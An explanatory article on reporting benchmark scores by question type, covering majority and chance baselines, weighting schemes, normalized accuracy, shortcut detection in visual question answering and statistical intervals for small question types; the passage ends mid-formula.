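# Reporting Benchmark Scores by Question Type and Detecting Shortcuts

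## What scores by question type are and what counts as a shortcut

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well an AI model performs. The simplest result is the share of questions the model got right. Many benchmarks also have a separate score for each question type. A question type is a group of questions that are alike in their wording, the format of their answers, the skill they require, or the input a model needs to answer them. For example, a model that answers questions about photographs might score 80% on yes/no questions and 30% on counting questions.

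Readers tend to take scores by question type as a profile of what the model can and cannot do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the same habit for benchmarks in general, where researchers mostly report a good result on a set of mathematics problems as though it were mathematical ability itself. But if the counting questions in a benchmark contain a pattern that gives the answers away, a model can do well on them without counting. A shortcut is a pattern like this, which yields correct answers without the ability the question should test.

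A shortcut damages construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. An evaluator picks a phenomenon (counting, say), turns it into a task (questions that begin "How many"), scores the task with a metric (percentage correct) and draws a claim from the result (this model can count objects). A breakdown by question type repeats these steps for each type, and in the same benchmark the scores can support a claim about colour but not one about counting. Splitting the score is still good practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends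 checking whether the ability to be measured has components and, if so, measuring them separately or at least keeping them from confounding the result.

### Questions, answers and chance

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from VQA (visual question answering), an early dataset of questions about images. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (*VQA*, 2015) paid online workers to write three questions about each of 204,721 photographs and told them to try to stump a "smart robot". Ten other people then answered each question. A model gets full credit for an answer that at least three of the ten gave, and two thirds of the credit for an answer that two of them gave. More than one answer to a question can therefore count as right.

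*Visual Question Answering*, a review of the field by Kafle and Kanan (2016), reports that VQA has 248,349 questions for training, 121,512 for validation and 244,302 for testing. During training, a program adjusts the model until its outputs match the known answers. Researchers use the validation questions to compare versions of the model, and the test questions, which the model has not been trained on, to produce the score they publish. VQA's questions were assigned to these sets at random, so any answer that is common in the training set is about equally common in the test set. Most benchmarks for today's models that handle both text and images contain only test questions, and the models have already been trained on other material.

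The two main answer formats are multiple-choice, where the model picks from a list, and open, where it produces the answer itself. Evaluators of language models often reserve "open-ended" for tasks with many acceptable responses, such as essays, which need a marking scheme. In VQA the term also covers questions with short answers, and 89% of the answers about photographs are a single word.

Random guessing gets a multiple-choice question with K options right with probability 1/K, or 25% of the time when there are four. This chance score can differ between question types in the same benchmark. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of models on 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions with diagrams, maps and traffic scenes, and reports the chance score for each of seven subjects. It is close to 25% for six of them but 33.24% for the driving test, presumably because those questions have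 fewer options. Aya-Vision-8B, a small open model, got its highest subject score on the driving test, but that score, 29.16%, was below chance.

Random guessing is a poor baseline for open questions. VQA's 1,000 most common answers cover most of the dataset, and picking among them at random would almost never give the right one. Yet answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66% in the 2015 tests. A better baseline is the majority baseline, the score from always giving a question type's most common answer. This score depends on the answer prior, which is how often each answer is correct within that type.

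An invented example shows how these numbers fit together. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 open questions about photographs, and one model gets these results:

| Question type | Questions | Most common answer | Majority baseline | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 600 | "yes" | 75% | 80% |
| Colour | 300 | "white" | 25% | 50% |
| Counting | 100 | "2" | 30% | 30% |
| All questions | 1,000 | | 55.5% | 66% |

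The model's raw score is highest on yes/no questions, where it is 5 points above the baseline. Its largest margin over the baseline is 25 points, on colour questions. On counting questions it scored 30%, the same as a program that always answers "2" would. The counting score alone is therefore no evidence that the model counts, but it doesn't prove that the model isn't counting either, since a model that counts badly could also score 30%.

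### Ways of sorting the questions

The categories in the invented table overlap, a flaw that real tables share. "Is the car red?" is both a yes/no question and a colour question, but the table can count it only once. Yes/no is an answer format, while colour is closer to a skill. Researchers have sorted benchmark questions by at least four different principles, and each groups questions that another would separate.

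The easiest method is to sort questions by their opening words, which takes a few lines of code and no human judgement. VQA has 65 such types. *MUTANT* (2020), a paper on training methods for the dataset, lists "how many", "what color", "what sport", "is there", "what is the" and "which" among them. But questions with the same opening can require different skills. Of the VQA questions "How many zebras are there?" and "How many calories are in this pizza?", only the first is about counting. The method also relies on people using stock phrasings. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), which introduced a dataset of questions from blind people, compared first words in the two datasets. In VizWiz, 27.88% of questions start with a word that begins fewer than 5% of questions, compared with 13.4% in the second version of VQA.

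Most VQA papers split scores by answer format: yes/no, number and other. Some papers call these three groups "question types", while others use that term for the 65 openings, and *Check It Again* (2021) warns readers that the two are different. Answer format is useful to know because it largely determines the majority baseline, but it doesn't identify the ability a question tests. "Is this man crying?" and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" are both yes/no questions, but a person who could answer the first at a glance might need to think about the second. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, called the three-way split too coarse to be useful.

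The 2015 results support them. One of the simpler models in that paper, which combined a bag of question words with image features, scored 37.37% on "other" questions. It scored within seven points of that figure on about half of the finer types the paper lists in that group, but its scores on the rest varied widely. It scored 81.12% on questions that open with "what sport", 59.70% on "what animal" and 13.94% on "why". The low "why" score is not clear evidence of a failure of reasoning, since people who could see the picture scored only 21.50% on those questions. Kafle and Kanan's 2016 review explains that the marking rule lowers these scores, because for more than 59% of "why" questions, fewer than three of the ten people had given exactly the same answer, which made full credit impossible.

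The most ambitious approach is to sort questions by the skill they test. In 2017 Kafle and Kanan built the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC), a dataset of over 1.6 million questions divided into twelve types. The types include object presence ("Is there a cat in the image?"), counting ("How many horses are there?"), colour ("What color is the man's tie?"), positional reasoning ("What is to the left of the man on the sofa?") and sentiment ("How is she feeling?"). Another type is deliberately absurd questions about things that are not in the picture, where the correct answer is "Does Not Apply".

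At this scale, most of the data had to be labelled using templates and pattern-matching rules. Questions from an older dataset counted as counting questions only if they began with "How many" and had an answer between 1 and 16, so the counting score doesn't cover empty scenes or crowds. A question labelled with one skill may also require others. To name the colour of a man's tie, a model must first find the man and then the tie, so a wrong answer on a colour question may come from failing to find either. Some types are also easier to guess than others. In TDIUC, sport questions have 12 distinct answers between them, while positional questions have 1,300.

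The fourth principle, the input a question needs, bears most directly on shortcuts. Dang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the text and options alone determine the answer to each question, and then had people check the labels. This gave 2,363 image-required questions and 185 text-sufficient ones, although the main text of their paper presents every question as needing its image. The discrepancy probably arose because their automatic filter looked for pages with non-text visual structures such as diagrams, and a question may not need the diagram on its page. Across five commercial models, average accuracy was 65.83% on image-required questions and 85.63% on text-sufficient ones.

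Even a careful label of this kind records only what a question needs in principle, and a model may answer correctly without it. When Dang and colleagues removed the images, all five models still answered the same 497 questions correctly. At most 185 of those can be text-sufficient, so without the images, all five models correctly answered at least 312 questions that were labeled as requiring them.

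### Where shortcuts come from

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a shortcut in image and video benchmarks as any pattern that makes the visual input unnecessary in a task designed to measure visual understanding. It distinguishes two origins of such patterns.

One shortcut is to use knowledge the model already has. An example is the question "How tall is the refrigerator?" Refrigerators don't vary much in height, so a language model that has read a lot about household appliances can give a good estimate without any visual input. People can do this too. In the 2015 VQA study, volunteers who read the questions without seeing the pictures still got about 21% of the "other" questions right by using common sense.

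The second source of shortcuts is the benchmark itself. Over half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about spaces filmed on video, are "2". CV-Bench includes depth questions, which ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that feature them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that feature one. This pattern is an accident of how the designers chose scenes and filled in templates, so a model cannot infer it from general knowledge. It has to learn the pattern from the benchmark or from training data produced by the same process.

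If models answer from knowledge, those with larger language components, which have absorbed more facts, should score higher with the image removed. Brown and colleagues found that pattern on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with figures, but not on VSI-Bench, where scores without the video stayed flat as the models grew. The flat scores show only that larger models have no advantage without the video. VSI-Bench may still be open to shortcuts, because a model could learn the benchmark's own regularities.

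Some shortcuts reflect both general knowledge and patterns in the dataset. VQA's training and validation sets contain the question "What color are the trees?" 73 times, and for 70 of them the majority answer is "green". A model could have learned that answer from general facts about trees or from the dataset, and its score would be the same.

Multiple-choice options may also contain text-only cues that reveal the answer. A common example is a correct option that is longer and more specific than the others because the question writer wrote it more carefully.

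### When a cue is legitimate

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that no list of forbidden cues can work, because whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the question. The paper studies multiple-choice questions about medical images and defines a shortcut as a signal that is irrelevant to the ability a question is meant to test but lets a model choose the right option more often than chance. An arrow drawn on a scan is harmless, even necessary, when the task is to name the structure under it, but when the task is to find the abnormality, the arrow shows where it is. A patient's age or sex may be part of the clinical reasoning or may simply point to the answer. A chest tube can be the subject of a question, but when the question asks for a diagnosis, the tube can reveal that a doctor has already made one and begun treatment.

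The same is true of the refrigerator question. It would be a good question in a quiz on household knowledge, where remembering the usual height is the ability being tested. It is a problem only because VSI-Bench is meant to measure whether a model can judge size from video.

Dang and colleagues attribute the success of models without images mostly to subject knowledge and the elimination of implausible options, which they regard as normal exam technique and not a fault in the benchmark. Under Brown and colleagues' definition, the same behaviour is a shortcut because it makes the picture redundant. Which view is right depends on what the score is used to claim. Elimination is legitimate if the claim is that a model would pass a Vietnamese school exam, since students do it too, but it is a shortcut if the claim is that the model can read the diagrams, and points earned that way shouldn't count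 as evidence that it can.

### From the wording to the usual answer

The most common shortcut in question answering is to identify a question's type from its first words and give the usual answer for that type. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that models of the time overwhelmingly answered "2" to "how many" questions whatever the object, "white" to "what color is" and "yes" to "is the". For "what sport", the most common training answer was "tennis". Models learn this shortcut because training favours whatever produces correct answers, and the opening words are easier to use than an image that is hard to interpret.

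An experiment in Kafle and Kanan's 2016 review shows how much a model's accuracy could depend on a question's wording. They asked the system that had won that year's VQA competition to identify the sport in photographs, phrasing the question three ways. Its accuracy was 33.6% for "What are they doing?", 78% for "What are they playing?" and 86.4% for "What sport are they playing?" The first gap is partly reasonable, since "standing" or "running" can be a valid answer to a vague question. The second is harder to justify, because anyone who can recognize a tennis match will name it just as readily without the word "sport" in the question.

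Questions that begin "Is there" show most clearly how much the two steps can raise a score. Kafle and Kanan calculated that answering "yes" to all of them in VQA's training and validation sets scores 85.2%. The score is so high because people looking at a photograph seldom ask whether it contains an elephant unless it does. Their later paper reports that "yes" is the correct answer to 79% of questions that begin "Is there a". The scoring rule probably raises the score too, because "yes" gets full marks whenever three people out of ten said it, even if the other seven said "no".

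In the 2015 results for "is there" questions, a model that saw only the question scored 86.50%, and one that also saw the image scored 86.37%. People who saw the photographs scored 96.43%. The 85.2% comes from a different portion of the dataset, so gaps of a point or so mean little, but a reader who saw "86% on object presence" in a breakdown could not tell that giving the same one-word answer every time scores nearly as well.

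The results were similar for number questions, where the best model in the 2015 paper scored 36.77%, barely better than the 35.77% from always giving the most popular answer for each question opening. On "other" questions, the same two methods scored 43.08% and 9.38%, so the model had plainly learned something from the questions and pictures in that part of the benchmark.

### Separate scores and separate training

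A breakdown by question type separates results at test time, but it doesn't show whether the training data was also separated. In pooled training, one model learns from questions of all types; in per-type training, a separate model learns from the questions of each type. Either kind of training can be reported with a score for each type or with one overall score, which for per-type models is calculated from their combined answers. The 2015 VQA paper, for example, trains pooled models and reports a score for each type. The kind of training matters when comparing counting scores, because a pooled model has to infer from the question that the answer should be a number, while a model trained only on counting questions doesn't have to.

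## Computing a score for each type and an overall score

For both pooled and per-type models, an evaluator computes a score for each question type by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of questions of that type. To combine these into one overall score, the evaluator must also decide how much each type should count, and that decision can change which of two models scores higher.

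Suppose a benchmark has T question types and N questions in all. Type t has n_t questions, and a model answers a share a_t of them correctly. The usual overall scores are:

- simple accuracy = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + n_T a_T) / N
- arithmetic mean-per-type accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) / T
- harmonic mean-per-type accuracy = T / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/a_T)

In the previous section's invented benchmark, the model scores 80%, 50% and 30% on the three types. Its simple accuracy is 66%, its arithmetic mean is 53.3% and its harmonic mean is 45.6%. Simple accuracy is the highest here because the model's best type is also the largest. The harmonic mean is the lowest because low scores affect it most, and a score of zero on any type makes it zero.

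### How the choice of average changes a ranking

Kafle and Kanan proposed the two mean-per-type scores for visual question answering in 2017, along with the TDIUC dataset. The models they tested are now outdated, but the results show the effect of each formula clearly because the question types differ so much in size. TDIUC has 657,134 questions about object presence and only 521 about what objects can be used for, such as "What object can be used to break glass?"

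The table below shows four of their models. MLP is a plain four-layer network that receives a numerical summary of the question and another of the image. MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling) combines the two summaries so that every element of one interacts with every element of the other. MCB-A adds spatial attention, which gives more weight to the parts of the image relevant to the question. The question-only model is a simple classifier that never receives the image. All scores are percentages, and the question counts cover the training and test sets together.

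| Question type | Questions | Majority baseline | Question-only | MLP | MCB | MCB-A | MCB-A, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 657,134 | 50.00 | 69.06 | 92.33 | 91.84 | 93.64 | 93.64 |
| Absurd | 366,654 | 100.00 | 96.71 | 95.96 | 83.44 | 84.82 | 84.82 |
| Colour | 195,564 | 22.74 | 37.60 | 53.64 | 56.93 | 68.54 | 49.40 |
| Counting | 164,762 | 36.19 | 44.51 | 51.12 | 50.29 | 51.01 | 20.80 |
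| Subordinate object recognition | 93,555 | 7.16 | 21.40 | 80.55 | 84.63 | 85.54 | 23.22 |
| Scene recognition | 66,706 | 26.90 | 53.18 | 91.45 | 92.04 | 93.06 | 38.53 |
| Positional reasoning | 38,326 | 6.05 | 14.23 | 21.87 | 33.34 | 35.40 | 10.76 |
| Sport recognition | 31,644 | 22.05 | 18.87 | 90.24 | 92.47 | 92.77 | 75.38 |
| Other attributes | 28,676 | 24.23 | 36.13 | 41.79 | 53.24 | 56.72 | 15.09 |
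| Activity recognition | 8,530 | 21.63 | 10.81 | 39.22 | 51.42 | 52.35 | 48.47 |
| Sentiment | 2,095 | 44.64 | 52.84 | 58.33 | 65.46 | 66.25 | 20.41 |
| Object utility | 521 | 11.70 | 16.37 | 13.45 | 33.92 | 35.09 | 26.20 |
| **Simple accuracy** | 1,654,167 | 51.15 | 62.74 | 81.07 | 79.20 | 81.86 | |
| **Arithmetic mean** | | 31.11 | 39.31 | 60.87 | 65.75 | 67.90 | 42.24 |
| **Harmonic mean** | | 17.53 | 25.93 | 42.80 | 58.03 | 60.47 | 27.28 |

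MLP beats MCB on simple accuracy, 81.07% to 79.20%, although MCB scores higher on nine of the twelve types. MLP's lead comes from the absurd questions, which make up 22% of the dataset and on which it scores 12.5 points higher. Without them, MCB would be ahead by roughly one point. The question-only model scored 96.71% on the absurd questions, higher than MLP, so a model can do very well on the type that decides the ranking without using the image.

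MCB leads MLP by about 5 points on the arithmetic mean and by 15 on the harmonic mean. Much of the harmonic gap comes from utility questions, the smallest type. The published percentages are consistent with a test set containing 171 utility questions, of which MLP got 23 right and MCB 58. Dropping this type would shrink the harmonic gap from 15.2 points to 8.7.

Weighting types equally therefore has a drawback, because one utility question affects the arithmetic mean as much as more than a thousand object presence questions. A model called RAU (recurrent answering units), which works through a question in several steps, beat MCB-A on simple accuracy by 84.26% to 81.86% but lost to it on the arithmetic mean by 67.81% to 67.90%. Each utility question is worth about 0.05 points of that mean, so two more correct answers to utility questions would have put RAU ahead, in a test set of roughly half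 a million questions. Simple accuracy has the opposite problem, because a model could get every utility question wrong and lose only 0.03 points.

Kafle and Kanan prefer the mean-per-type scores because researchers want systems with many abilities, and a rare question type may test as important an ability as a common one does. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a sensible list of types. TDIUC lists colour separately from other attributes such as shape. Merging the two would cut their combined weight from 2/12 to 1/11 without changing any answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same problem in a method for combining whole benchmarks, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight.

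### Baselines and chance correction

MCB-A scored about the same on counting (51.01%) as on activity recognition (52.35%), which covers questions like "What is the girl doing?", but it beat the baselines by much more on activity recognition. On counting, the majority baseline scores 36.19% and the question-only model scores 44.51%, so MCB-A is only 6.5 points above the better baseline. On activity recognition, it is more than 30 points above. Its margin is also wide on colour, where it scored 68.54% against baselines of 22.74% and 37.60%.

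These margins are only a rough guide to how much the image helped. MCB-A processes the question in a more powerful way than the question-only model, so a stronger model without the image might have closed some of the gap. The majority baseline also uses the correct type label for every question, an advantage no model had, which is how the question-only model could score below it on activity and sport questions.

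A common way to put types with different baselines on one scale is chance correction. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, with probability c of guessing right. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

*ArchitectureIQ* (2026) has 500 questions about training neural networks, each with three candidates, so random guessing would score 33.3% on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58% on questions about architecture, 87% on questions about optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network during training) and 85% on questions that mix the two. Corrected for chance, these scores are 37%, 80.5% and 77.5%. The optimizer score was one and a half times the architecture score before the correction and more than twice as high after it. The choice of average hardly matters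 in this benchmark because the types have similar numbers of questions (170, 168 and 162). The overall accuracy is 76.4%, and the arithmetic mean of the type scores is 76.7%.

The derivation assumes that a model either gets an answer right without guessing or picks at random from all the options. A model that always rules out one wrong option out of three, then picks at random between the other two, gets 50% right. The formula converts that to 25%, as though the model had answered a quarter of the questions correctly without guessing and picked at random on the rest. The formula can also give negative scores. Aya-Vision-8B's 29.16% on the Vietnamese driving test, where chance was 33.24%, becomes −6%.

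For open questions, an evaluator can replace chance with the majority baseline. The result is the model's improvement over the baseline as a share of the maximum possible improvement. For MCB-A, this is 23% on counting and 59% on colour. The formula is undefined for absurd questions because their baseline is 100%, which makes the denominator zero.

Correcting for chance also changes how much each question type counts in an average. Dividing by (1 − chance) doubles the effect of each point gained on a balanced yes/no type but barely changes the effect of a point gained on an open type with a baseline near zero. Correction can therefore reverse the order of two models on the arithmetic mean, even though their order within each type stays the same.

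### Common and rare answers

A single type can hide an imbalance of its own. In TDIUC, the answer "two" covers over 35% of the counting questions. Normalized accuracy deals with this by grouping a type's questions by their correct answer, computing the accuracy for each group, and averaging the groups equally. If type t has K distinct answers, and the model is right on a share b_k of the questions whose answer is k, then:

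normalized accuracy = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K) / K

TDIUC's counting questions have 16 distinct answers. Grouping the questions by answer and averaging accuracy across the groups lowers the score for always answering "two" from 36.19% to 6.25%, because that answer is right for every question in one group and wrong for every question in the other 15. The same change lowers MCB-A's counting score from 51.01% to 20.80%.

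The most striking drop is in subordinate object recognition, where questions give a broad category and ask for the specific thing ("What kind of furniture is in the picture?"). MCB-A scored 85.54% on this type before normalization and 23.22% after. The type has 385 distinct answers, but the 25 most common ones cover over 80% of the questions, so a model can score well overall while failing to recognize most of the objects. The score for scene recognition also falls sharply, from 93.06% to 38.53%, while sport recognition falls only from 92.77% to 75.38%. The object presence score doesn't change, because exactly half the answers are "yes".

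Kafle and Kanan interpret a large drop as a sign that a model has learned which answers are common. That may be part of the cause, but rare answers also have fewer training examples, so even a model that recognized objects without this shortcut would do worse on unusual ones. Their training experiments indicate that the rare answers were at least partly learnable, since MCB did better on them when trained only on rare answers.

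Normalized accuracy is noisy too. The 521 utility questions have 187 distinct answers, so many of those answers can have only one or two questions in the test set, yet each gets the same weight as the most common answer. Normalized accuracy is also calculated as if every answer were equally likely. If "two" is the right answer to a third of the "how many" questions people ask, simple accuracy better estimates how often they will get a right answer.

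### The mix of question types

When two models answer the same questions, their type scores have the same weights in the overall score. A model that scores higher on every type therefore also scores higher on simple accuracy and any other weighted average. The choice of weights can change which model ranks higher only if each model scores higher on at least one type, as MLP and MCB do.

The ranking of current language models often changes from one subject to another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions from dozens of benchmarks by subject and tested 15 open-weight models on them. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Among pairs with overall scores within 5 points of each other, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points per subject. Random error accounts for some of the larger gap per subject,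 because it cancels out less in a small group of questions than in the full set.

How much reweighting changes a ranking depends on the benchmark. *BenchScope* (2026) applied 10,000 random sets of weights to a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models reached first place. In *ReLE* (2026), which ranks 304 models on Chinese-language tasks, 65% of the models moved substantially under new weights. The paper acknowledges that some movement is mathematically inevitable and that only its size is informative. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark on judging how urgently a patient needs care, giving the four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy but left the ranking broadly the same.

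A stranger result is possible when the two models answer different mixes of questions. Suppose model A takes a test with 100 easy and 900 hard questions, and model B takes one with 900 easy and 100 hard questions:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% of 100 | 45% of 900 | 50% |
| Model B | 90% of 900 | 40% of 100 | 85% |

A is 5 points better on both types but 35 points worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Gene Ontology* (2016), a guide to statistical pitfalls in genetics, illustrates it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men and women had applied to different departments, so the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, even though the rates within individual departments were similar, and in most departments slightly higher for women.

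The remedy is to apply the same weights to both models' type scores. With half the weight on each type, A scores 70% and B 65%. With 90% of the weight on easy questions, A scores 90% and B 85%. A leads by 5 points with any weights because it leads by 5 points on each type.

The mix of question types can change unintentionally, such as when an evaluator compares scores from two versions of a benchmark or leaves out the questions that a model refused to answer. Brown and colleagues' filtered version of VSI-Bench has a different mix from the original, so part of any change in a model's overall score comes from the mix. The mix can also differ between similar benchmarks in different languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that more than half of the questions in MMLU, a widely used English test of academic knowledge, are about the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of its Korean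 counterpart is about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model might therefore score lower on the Korean test because it is worse at Korean or because it is worse at technical subjects.

The best weights reflect how the model will be used, if that is known. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights each domain by how often users are expected to ask about it, and allows those weights to be uncertain. But reweighting corrects only for differences in the mix of types the evaluator has defined. If the "hard" questions in one test are harder than those in the other, comparing the two overall scores is still unfair.

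### Whether the types are balanced and distinct

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a number called HARMONY to warn readers when an overall score depends heavily on part of a benchmark. Their method first sorts the questions into clusters, putting two questions together if the model spreads its probability over possible answers in a similar way for both. It then computes the accuracy a_i in each cluster and the overall accuracy μ. Each cluster gets a mass proportional to

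w_i × exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

where w_i is the cluster's share of the questions and b sets how quickly the mass shrinks as the cluster's accuracy departs from the average. HARMONY is the entropy of these masses (a measure of how evenly they are spread), scaled to run from 0 to 1.

They computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science, so a model that is good at biology can appear good at science overall. They then removed questions that were very similar to one another. The models' accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY but shifted by statistically significant amounts on those with low HARMONY.

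HARMONY is hard to interpret because it combines cluster sizes with differences in accuracy. If two clusters hold 90% and 10% of the questions, a model that is equally accurate on both gets a HARMONY of only 0.47. If the clusters are equal in size, a model that scores 90% on one and 50% on the other gets the maximum score of 1, because both are equally far from the average of 70%. Yet Uzunoğlu and colleagues use those same two percentages as an example of an average that describes neither part. HARMONY may be useful for screening many benchmarks, but a table of type scores and question counts is more informative about any one of them.

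Question types with different names can also measure the same ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, checks for this by analysing which models get which questions right. Its method builds on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. It jointly estimates how difficult each question is, how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and how strong each model is on several underlying abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labels for what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 found two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety.

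Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but BBQ and part of HarmBench did not. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes and usually counts as a safety benchmark, but its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A low score may therefore mean that a model mixed up the people in the question. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Its standard and contextual questions correlated with safety, but its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, correlated more with reasoning.

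This means that two columns in a breakdown may measure nearly the same thing, which an equal-weight average would then count twice. The evidence is indirect, though, because scores on two types can also rise together across models when newer models are better at everything or when both types are open to the same shortcut. Ai2 also notes that the dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, and that all the models it used came out by March 2025.

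### How precise a type score is

Each type's score is based on fewer questions than the overall score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that its designers could have written. The standard error of an accuracy a on n questions is then √(a(1 − a)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. At 50% accuracy, the interval is about ±3 points for 953 questions, ±13 points for 54, and ±28 points for 12. The best human result on the mixed questions in *ArchitectureIQ* comes from only 12 questions.

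This formula fails for small types, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, demonstrated with simulated results. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula when n is large.) With 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples were worse. A model that gets 12 out of 12 right receives an interval of ±0, as if its perfection were certain. They recommend the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

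(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 12 out of 12, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%, and the Bayesian one is almost identical. They also advise against relying on the size of the whole benchmark to justify the simpler formula, since each sub-task needs an interval of its own.

If a photograph is blurred, a model may get every question about it wrong, so three questions about one photograph provide less information than three questions about three different photographs. To account for this, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations from the mean within each group of related questions, then square each sum. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

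Another method is to resample whole groups. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) had 154 test cases from only 24 source tables, so it computed intervals by resampling the tables 10,000 times and keeping all the cases from each table drawn. With photographs, an evaluator would resample images, keep every question about each one and recompute all the type scores each time. This also preserves the connection between a counting question and a colour question about the same picture. Clustered standard errors are also unreliable with few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that let accuracy vary between groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

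### Comparing models type by type

Two models that take the same test usually find many of the same questions hard, so comparing them question by question can give a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose A gets 60 of 100 counting questions right and B gets 50. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a difference of 10 points, ±14, which could easily be chance. Now suppose both models were right on 46 questions, both were wrong on 36, only A was right on 14, and only B was right on 4. The 82 questions on which they agree don't show which model is better. Using the difference on each question narrows the interval to ±8 points. McNemar's test gives a 3% probability that a fair coin would split the 18 disagreements at least as unevenly as 14 to 4.

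Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that across 40 comparisons of language models, the paired method typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one. Under assumptions that Miller considers realistic, it still needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. With 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect that reliably is 13.2 points. Averaging ten answers to each question lowers this to 7.5 points. Many question types have about 198 questions or fewer, so modest differences on them will usually go undetected.

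A breakdown also creates many chances to find a difference that isn't there. If two models are equally good on all of 12 types, and an evaluator runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The Bonferroni correction requires each test to pass at 5%/12, or about 0.4%. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. The smallest p-value must pass at 5%/12, the next at 5%/11, and so on until one fails. By Kotawala's formula, the Bonferroni correction for 12 types raises the number of questions needed by about 75%. An evaluator who named one type of interest before seeing the results doesn't need these extra questions.

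The right test depends on whether the claim is about these particular types or about types in general. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the subjects as a sample from all the subjects MMLU might have covered, the intervals overlapped and three different models could have been fourth. In individual subjects, one model was clearly the best on clinical knowledge, but nearly all were equivalent on virology.

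Kotawala gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions, where the fourth- and fifth-placed models were 6.6 points apart. If the questions are treated as independent, 432 would be enough to detect a gap of that size. But the gap came mainly from certain subjects, and accounting for this raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has.

The same distinction explains a result about medical images. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) introduced Multi-Med, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether models notice mismatched images, false premises and misleading suggestions. They divided the set into 20 cells of 31 to 67 questions, one for each combination of four question types and five kinds of image, and ranked ten models within each cell. They tested the average ranks and found no significant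 difference among the top four models, although those models' overall accuracies ranged from 57.1% to 72.9%.

The test shows only that 20 cells are too few to establish a consistent order among the four models across kinds of question and image. It doesn't show that the models are equally good, partly because it uses ranks, which count winning a cell by 30 points the same as winning it by one. On 1,000 independent questions, a gap of 15.8 points would be more than seven standard errors. Some of Multi-Med's questions are variations on others, which makes the true standard error larger, but the gap would still be significant even if the standard error were three times as large.

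For types with very few questions, an evaluator can borrow information from the others. In partial pooling, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains it, estimates that rest on little data move towards the group average, while those with plenty of data stay close to their own results. A common version, used in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, treats the accuracies of related types as draws from a shared distribution with mean μ and strength ν. If a model gets C of N questions right, the estimate is:

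(νμ + C) / (ν + N)

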